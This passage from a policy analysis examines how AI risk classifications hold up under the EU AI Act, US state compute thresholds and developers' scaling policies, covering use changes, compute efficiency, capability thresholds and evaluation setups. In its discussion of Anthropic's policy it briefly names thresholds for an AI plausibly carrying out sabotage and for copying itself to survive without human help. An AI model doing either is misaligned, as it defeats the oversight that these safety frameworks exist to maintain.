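The European Commission interprets the Article 6(3) exemption for listed uses narrowly. It treats the four conditions as a closed list, contrary to Gasiola's reading, and rejects any separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. A low score on a risk matrix therefore wouldn't exempt a system. The provider has to show that the task fits one of the conditions and that the system doesn't materially influence the decision.

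The draft's examples show how little it can take to lose the exemption:

| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt under this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Correcting the grammar of an asylum decision | Replacing a human's plan with a substantially different one |
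| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Pointing a benefits official to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in the particular case |

The software in the two columns could be nearly identical. A provider using a language model might move its system from one column to the other by changing a sentence in its instructions to the model.

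Profiling, which always rules out the exemption, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them. Checking shipments for customs risk isn't profiling if the system assesses the goods.

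Profiling can keep a system high-risk even when the people profiled aren't the ones the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for odd patterns in a company's hiring decisions, which would normally qualify for the exemption. But it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk. A provider that checks only whether its system profiles applicants would get the tier wrong.

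### One summariser, five uses

Suppose a company sells a tool that uses a language model to summarise documents. The table applies the draft guidelines to five uses of this tool and splits the second by who is using it. It assumes that the provider intends each use, or that a customer has taken on the provider's role under Article 25. The last column is a judgement about who could see the change.

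| Use | Tier | Fact that would change the tier | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Not high-risk | The notes serve to monitor or evaluate staff | Managers and staff |
| Applicant prepares a job application | Not high-risk | The employer takes over the tool to assess candidates | The employer |
| Employer prepares applications for review | Exempt if purely descriptive | The summaries start to assess suitability | Recruiters |
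| Ranking applicants | High-risk, with no exemption | The tool stops evaluating people | The employer |
| Summarising asylum files for an authority | Exempt if neutral | The summaries judge credibility, add facts or apply the law | A caseworker who also reads the file |
| Advising patients | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | The provider offers it for diagnosis or treatment | The provider and device regulators |

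Using an AI tool to take meeting notes is harmless, but a manager could also ask it who contributed least this quarter. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers, so this request moves the tool towards the high-risk tier if such requests become part of how the company manages people. The provider may never find out about the new use, especially if it has promised not to read its customers' data.

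For job applications, the tier depends on who controls the tool. The European Commission gives the example of a system that suggests changes to a candidate's CV to improve their chance of an interview. The system may well affect who gets the job, but it is outside the listed use because the candidate runs it and the employer has no control over it.

An employer can also use a system to extract information from CVs and organise it in a searchable database, which the draft would exempt. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the letter for preparatory tasks. The error doesn't affect the exemption, since meeting one condition is enough, but it suggests that the categories are easy to confuse.) A competence profile that affects who gets shortlisted is high-risk. A summary falls between the two. Reducing a four-page CV to three lines means deciding what the recruiter will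 see, and if one of those lines is "strong leadership experience", the tool has evaluated the candidate.

Ranking applicants is the clearest case. The ranking influences whom recruiters consider, so it doesn't matter that they can override it. Once the high-risk duties apply, an employer will have to tell applicants that it is using such a system. But an employer that hasn't realised its summariser is high-risk won't know that it has to.

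The asylum example is harder to classify. The Commission would exempt neutral summaries of interviews, but not if the system introduces elements that weren't in the applicant's statements, which language models sometimes do by mistake. The conditions in Article 6(3) are about what the provider intends, so an occasional error probably doesn't change the tier, but a tool that often makes this mistake is hard to call neutral. A caseworker could catch the errors by comparing each summary with the transcript, but the office presumably bought the summariser so that its staff could read fewer transcripts.

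If the asylum-file summariser is one module of an assistant that also flags inconsistencies in the applicant's story, the whole assistant is high-risk and the summariser can't be exempted separately. This listed use covers only systems for public authorities and those acting on their behalf. An applicant's lawyer who uses the same tool to summarise the same file and identify statements that look weak does not fall under this listed use.

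AI that advises patients is mostly classified through the product route, which depends on whether an outside body has to assess the product. The European Commission gives no worked medical example, but EU medical device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A summariser that only shortens a leaflet about hospital parking isn't a medical device, but it very likely becomes one if the provider offers it for deciding whether a patient's chest pain needs treatment. Annex III also lists sorting emergency patients by urgency, so the chest pain version could be high-risk by both routes.

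In most of these cases, the people best placed to notice a new use work for the organisation that benefits from it. National authorities can re-examine a system that its provider classified as not high-risk, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. They can find exempted systems in the EU database, but a meeting tool that was never on the high-risk list won't be there.

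### When the risk changes and the tier doesn't

A system can also become riskier while its use stays the same. It may reach different patients or far more people, operate with less supervision, or become linked to other systems. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7(2) requires it to look at how widely people use such systems, how autonomously the systems act, whether a human can override them, how vulnerable the affected people are and whether the outcome is reversible. But these factors mostly play no part when a provider checks its own system against Annex III.

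**Other patients.** The US health records company Epic supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, and is 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

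The difference in patients may explain only part of that gap, because the results also depend on how researchers define sepsis and when they say it began. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) avoided some of this problem by comparing nine hospitals in a single network. The model's performance varied between hospitals and tended to be worse where sepsis and cancer were more common. Epic has since revised the model, so these results describe an earlier version, but a model like this would still have the same tier under the AI Act in all nine hospitals.

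**Other users.** In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group. This was partly because people left out important details or didn't take up a correct suggestion.

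The models in that experiment date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. They may also be better at asking for missing details, but a test of the model alone can't show this. A provider that has tested a medical assistant with doctors therefore knows rather little about how it will work for patients. If the assistant is already a high-risk medical device, opening it to patients changes its intended purpose and may require a new assessment, but doesn't change the tier.

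An AI system with the same error rate harms more people when more people are subject to it. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 1% of applicants does so to ten people at a company with 1,000 applicants and to 10,000 people on a platform with a million. The harm to each person may also grow, because someone the tool misjudges could be turned down by every employer that uses it. The list of high-risk uses doesn't account for either effect.

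The European Commission states explicitly that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under a listed use, so adding or removing reviewers doesn't move a system into or out of the high-risk tier. Supervision matters only as evidence for the exemption, for instance to show that a human had finished the work before the system improved it. This rule makes classification more consistent because raters don't have to judge how attentive a reviewer is, but it also means that the tier stays the same when the reviewer stops paying attention.

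Human supervision can also weaken without any change to the documents that describe it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill by relying on the AI, they also became worse at catching its mistakes, while the centres' descriptions of their human oversight would have stayed the same.

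**Links to other systems.** The draft covers this change better. Suppose a border authority uses AI to calculate how often travellers on each route overstay their visas. The results are only statistics, so the system isn't high-risk. The authority then adds an ordinary rule-based program, which isn't AI, to apply those statistics to named travellers and pick some for extra checks. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the Commission would treat the combination as a single high-risk system. It would do the same for AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This works when someone intends the combination, but if two departments connect their tools informally, there may be no provider who has described the combined system.

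Some duties adjust within the high-risk tier. Under Article 27, public bodies and certain private deployers, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a system. They must update the assessment if they consider that something in it has changed, such as who is affected, how often they use the system or how they supervise it. This duty covers many of the changes described here, but it applies only to some deployers and relies on them to notice the changes.

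### Whether any boundary around a system can hold

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that finer categories and better data won't fix problems like these, because classification treats a changing system as fixed. On this view, risk comes from interactions between software, institutions, markets and users rather than being a property of a system, and it changes as they react to one another and to the law. Classification assumes that a system has a clear boundary and behaves in much the same way wherever people use it. But companies repurpose and recombine systems, and a harmless model can become dangerous as part of a larger decision process. Companies also learn to design around the categories, for example by splitting a high-risk system into modules that each stay below the threshold.

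The AI Act classifies software by its intended use, and context is part of how that use is defined. The European Commission gives many examples of one capability falling into different tiers. A camera system that detects people at sea is high-risk if it helps border guards intercept them, but not if it is used only to send rescuers. Software that matches a traveller's face to their own passport doesn't count as remote biometric identification, which is a high-risk use, but it would if it compared the same face with a criminal database.

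The draft settles some questions that appliedAI found unclear in 2023. For example, an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it acts on its own behalf, so its system isn't high-risk as a law enforcement tool. The rule about linked systems also directly answers Paz's point about modules.

This reply works for the summariser, whose tier changes when its job does. It doesn't work for the sepsis model, which performed differently across hospitals even though they all used it for the same purpose. Paz is right that a classification can miss this kind of change, but offers no measured cases. Those that exist support a more modest conclusion than Paz's, that results from one setting are weak evidence about another. Better information can still help, since Wong and colleagues found the problem with an ordinary test on one hospital's own records.

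Legislators could try to capture more context by describing uses in more detail, with separate entries for large and small employers or for hospitals with different patients. Each new entry would also give raters more to disagree about, and the Delft experiment suggests that disagreement is already a problem. Paz would have regulators map the actors, incentives and feedback loops around a system, and simulate a rule before adopting it. That could help them decide what to put on the list, but a company would still need to know whether it must write the technical documentation, which it couldn't learn from a map of feedback loops. When the setting changes, requiring each hospital to test the model on its own patients would probably achieve more than moving the model to another tier.

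## Whether the tier holds when capability changes

Moving a model to a new hospital can change its risk even if the model stays the same. Developers also make models more capable, and tiers based on compute or capability are supposed to keep up. Compute thresholds classify models consistently but can go out of date within a year or two. A model's capability level depends on how it is tested, and developers keep rewriting the definitions of the levels.

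### Where the compute lines are

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it using criteria such as the model's size, its test results and its number of business users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

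California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. California counts operations from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as from the original training run. Only the legislature can change California's threshold, although a state department must recommend updates every year.

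None of these laws counts the computation a model uses while it answers. That mattered little when models answered immediately, but current models can often do better by reasoning for longer.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). Then they related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

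C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations needs 10^25 after about 15 months (log(10)/log(6) ≈ 1.29 years).

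The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Each LLaMA family had only four models, and the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues found suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an older figure of threefold a year. The table shows what some of these rates would mean.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time for a 10^26 ability to need 10^25 | Compute needed after three years for an ability that took 10^25 |
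|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *International AI Safety Report* | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 only | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^21 |

The last column matters because the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, three years ago. On the central estimate, a model as capable as the ones they had in mind might now need less than the 10^23 operations that the Commission looks for before treating a model as general-purpose. That is a long extrapolation, since it assumes efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the figure is well below 10^25.

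These rates also leave out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model and can gain ability with less training of their own. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 1.3 times a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so a threshold in dollars would go out of date even faster than one in operations.

A developer has now provided some direct evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, adds that many took considerably less and that the figure includes the training that follows the main run. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have taken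 more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

Those Claude models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish the safety report that the state requires for each frontier model at release. Its general duties under the law would remain if it has trained even one model large enough to meet the definition. The EU's lower threshold would still cover any of the Claude models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. California's threshold was meant for the most advanced models, but it has missed some of them within about a year of becoming law.

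backslashN considers this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* anticipated the difficulty and concluded that monitors would have to cover more and more compute to detect a given level of ability.

### Whether to lower the line or raise it

How the figure should be corrected depends on what the tier is for. If the tier stands for a fixed danger, such as real help with making a pathogen, the figure should fall about sixfold a year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. A working recipe stays just as dangerous when better models exist, unless defences have improved.

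If the tier is for the most advanced models, as the AI Act's definition suggests, the compute threshold should move with the frontier. On that reading, a model with 2023 abilities no longer belongs in the tier, however little compute its training took. 10^25 may then still be a reasonable threshold, and the calculation about ageing is less damaging than it first appears. But the Act also aims to prevent serious harm to health and safety, and for that purpose the definition seems too lenient towards older abilities that now take little compute to achieve.

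### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute is still useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while most capability tests need a model to test. Raters also have little to disagree about when they measure compute. Within a family of models built in the same way, capability rises fairly steadily with compute, so the model from a developer's largest run is usually a good one to assess first.

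A compute threshold also exempts the many small developers who couldn't afford enough compute to cross it. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A compute threshold needs to be paired with a way to cover the models it misses. The EU has one, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California has no equally quick way to cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would also cover many ordinary models, so regulators will probably have to rely more on designating individual models over time.

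Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects the results of training more closely than compute does, because it also falls when algorithms improve.

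But loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. The figures below are Kaplan's, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The index combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
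| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but the third-highest score. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Kaplan also warns that companies can change their loss figures by changing how they train and measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

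### What the company levels require

Capability thresholds try to measure the danger directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Part of Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them | Filters on dangerous requests, checks on trusted users, security against theft |
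| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, for more kinds of use |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Published assessments of abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, outside review |

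The policy also has a stricter column of recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, for example, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that not even its own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because a developer that stopped while others went ahead might leave the world less safe. Reaching a threshold therefore no longer brings a fixed set of duties the way the AI Act's high-risk tier does.

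The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties duties more closely to risk levels. It tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one, the company must normally have a response plan and review the case for safety before release.

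### When developers test again, and what they do with doubt

Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company missed that deadline by three days, and it then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. It kept the other trigger for new evaluations, a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts both extra computation and better algorithms.

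The current policy instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model the public can use. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

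Tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, or else to add stricter safeguards while checking that the model didn't need even stronger ones. In May 2025, Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

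This is a sensible rule when a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary safeguard. Google DeepMind leaves a similar margin by using early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the level.

The margin is harder to apply to automated research, where the safeguards are more expensive and the tests less clear. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force. In its public log of changes to the policy, it admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. One of the stricter level's requirements could thus apply to a model that had not been placed in that level, which is a fairly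 good way to handle doubt.

### How the levels have been rewritten

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Several could change a model's level while the model stayed the same:

| Date | Change | Probable effect on a model near the line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive without human help leads to more testing instead of automatic safeguards | Lower level |
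| March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research replace one, and a new one covers help for state weapons programmes | More levels to reach |
| February 2026 | Arguments for safety replace fixed lists of controls for future levels | Less certain duties |
| April 2026 | "Double the rate" refers to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity | Harder to reach |
| May 2026 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
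| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | Harder to reach |

Anthropic describes the April change as a clarification, but a company could pass the threshold on one of the two readings long before it did on the other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the simple assumptions that researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms and that algorithms are only one input to capability. On those assumptions, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only about 20% to 30%. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take a four- to ninefold increase in their output at first, and perhaps tenfold by now because the easy discoveries are gone.

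Anthropic made the July change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress may continue at the same pace. But the new wording leaves out a case that could still be dangerous, in which AI does most of the research while other inputs slow down. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI has changed its levels too. Its first framework, from December 2023, had four levels and covered persuasion, for which OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" in 2024. The April 2025 version dropped the medium level and the persuasion category, so the rating disappeared although o1 was no less persuasive. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a rival's behaviour can change the duties attached to a level.

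Supporters of frequent revision have a reasonable case, since the early levels described dangers that nobody could yet test for, and it would be foolish to keep a bad definition for the sake of consistency. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published alongside the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, even if some readers thought it had bound itself.

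A revision does less damage if the developer classifies its current models under both the old and new wording and publishes both results. Readers can then tell whether a model's level changed because of the model or the wording.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in advance

The threshold for automated research began to matter in practice in November 2026. A developer meets the threshold's second part if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold each year. Doubling the rate fits two years of that growth into one, so the yearly increase becomes 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

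In May, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, had already found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey on how useful the models were provided little evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

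Anthropic then gave METR much more access. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

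On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to a securities filing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this decision on how fast it was progressing overall and what it expected future models to do, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the document accompanying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had stated that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

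Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. But they leave a gap in the policy. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this same threshold. If the company has crossed it but none of its models has, that requirement arguably doesn't apply yet. The gap made little difference this time because Anthropic had already invited METR in.

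Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, interprets the evidence differently and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. The estimate is too uncertain to settle the question, because the threshold of 2 falls within the range of 1.3 to 3 and the result depends on which data are used. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when Anthropic counted models it used internally as well as released ones.

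The baseline for measuring progress matters just as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models had been improving almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Anthropic's rule compares current progress with the fastest earlier period. If the rule used the slower years before 2024, the company would have met the threshold much sooner.

A doubling in the pace of progress is also easy to detect by mistake. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated benchmark data. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two or three months. But when progress was steady, it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, so they recommend using it only to decide what needs a closer look.

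These problems give some support to a rule that includes expected progress. If AI research may soon speed up sharply, waiting for a clear measurement could leave too little time to add safeguards. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors, and METR adds that much of it was open to several interpretations. Someone with only the public documents can't repeat the classification.

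Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could catch up. The policy allows such a pause at any time but requires one at this level only in certain situations, for example when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

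### One model, two scores

Even a tier based on a simple test score can depend on how evaluators run the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. (ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result, which Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.) If a rule placed every model that scored above 80% in a stricter tier, two evaluators using different setups could put this model in different tiers on the same day.

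According to Ho and colleagues, a score can change a lot depending on the prompt, the amount of computation the model may use while answering, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the best performance out of a model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore makes two forecasts for each benchmark, one with little elicitation and one with much more.

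Allowing a model more attempts can greatly raise its chance of success. If it solves a task 20% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An attacker who can recognise a working answer gets nearly the full benefit, while one who can't test the answers gets much less. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out this technique, known as best-of-N, or had not prompted the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low.

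An evaluator should choose the setup to match the danger. For misuse, the setup should match the effort expected from a real adversary, as Anthropic's 2024 policy required. For accidents in ordinary use, the setup that customers get is more relevant. In both cases the rule needs to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Otherwise evaluators will make their own assumptions, as the engineers at the ammonia plant did about the length of the pipes.

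Testing may also get harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A fixed test is little help once every new model gets nearly everything right, and replacing it means setting the tier's threshold again on a new scale.

### When a released model crosses a line

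A developer or customer can make a model more capable after its release. Suppose a company tests a model in January by asking it questions about biology, and it falls just short of a threshold. In March the company adds web search and a tool for running code. In June a customer fine-tunes the model on laboratory protocols. By then the January result applies to a weaker system than the one people are using, even if the model keeps the same name.

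Reinforcement learning can also raise capability a lot. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index with almost the same pretraining loss, so most of the gain probably came from later stages of training.

Compute rules often miss capability changes made after training. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a customer that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25 operations. Most fine-tuning uses far less, and adding a search tool requires no training.

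Company policies cover more of these cases. OpenAI's framework applies to significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic's earlier policy required new tests after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. Under its current policy, a new tool for an old model doesn't clearly trigger a separate analysis, so the tool might not be assessed until the next Risk Report. Those reports can be six months apart and describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so the wait could be almost seven months.

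Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back or see what others add to the model. It therefore has to classify the model partly for tools and techniques that don't exist yet. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer for this kind of progress, so that a model would trigger stricter safeguards while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Developers of downloadable models can at least choose the tier by testing a version they have fine-tuned themselves and equipped with the best tools available.

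## How existing systems reclassify, and where they fail

A developer may add a margin for a model's future abilities to try to avoid having to reclassify it. Most schemes instead allow for the need to reclassify and have a rule for reopening the decision.

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification (AI Act) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The provider, at first | No fixed time |
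| Yearly review (AI Act) | The calendar | European Commission | Almost 22 months for the first report |
| Delegated act (AI Act) | Evidence that a new use is as risky as the listed ones | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually at least three months after adoption |
| New EU law | Political agreement | Parliament and Council | About 11 months for the "nudification" ban, counted from the scandal that preceded it |
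| Overruling a provider (AI Act) | An authority's doubts about an exemption | National authority | No record yet |
| US medical device classes | New information about a type of device | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | About 20 months from proposal to order in two cases |
| Exploit prediction scores | New data | A statistical model | One day |
| Hospital early-warning scores | New measurements of a patient | A nurse with a fixed scoring table | Minutes to 12 hours |
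| Canada's impact assessment | A schedule, or a change in what a system does | The department that runs it | No fixed time |

### Changes that reopen an assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the high-risk requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. For example, if the provider of a hiring tool replaces the underlying language model and the tool becomes less accurate for older applicants, that probably affects compliance, so the provider must repeat the assessment. A new colour scheme doesn't require a new assessment because it affects neither compliance nor the tool's purpose.

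The rule is mainly about renewing the evidence that a system complies, rather than reviewing its tier. The hiring tool remains high-risk after the change. A system outside the high-risk tier has no conformity assessment to reopen, so the rule never prompts its provider to recheck the tier.

Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be. One provider might list each type of retraining, with the data it will use and the accuracy the retrained model must reach. Another might write "periodic retraining to maintain performance" and treat almost any update as planned.

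The provider makes the first judgement about all of this. It also carries out the assessment itself for most uses in Annex III, because the European Parliament and Council currently foresee a role for outside bodies only for the biometric systems on that list. So if a provider calls its update minor, nobody else checks that decision unless an authority investigates.

Reassessment rules meant to catch risky changes can also discourage useful ones. Outside assessment is common in medicine, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and expense of repeating it often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. This avoids a new assessment, but the model can lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. The AI Act's grace period for older systems creates a similar incentive, because a provider keeps the exemption only while the design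 stays much the same.

### Whether it is still the same system

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers also alter the system through an interface the provider doesn't oversee. The provider insists it is still the same system, and its accuracy is stable. Many clinicians disagree because the explanations have become useless to them.

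If a system is retrained every night, the changes over a month might add up to a substantial modification under the EU AI Act even if no single night's change does. The Act's definition refers to "a change", and it isn't clear whether a series of small changes should be assessed separately or together.

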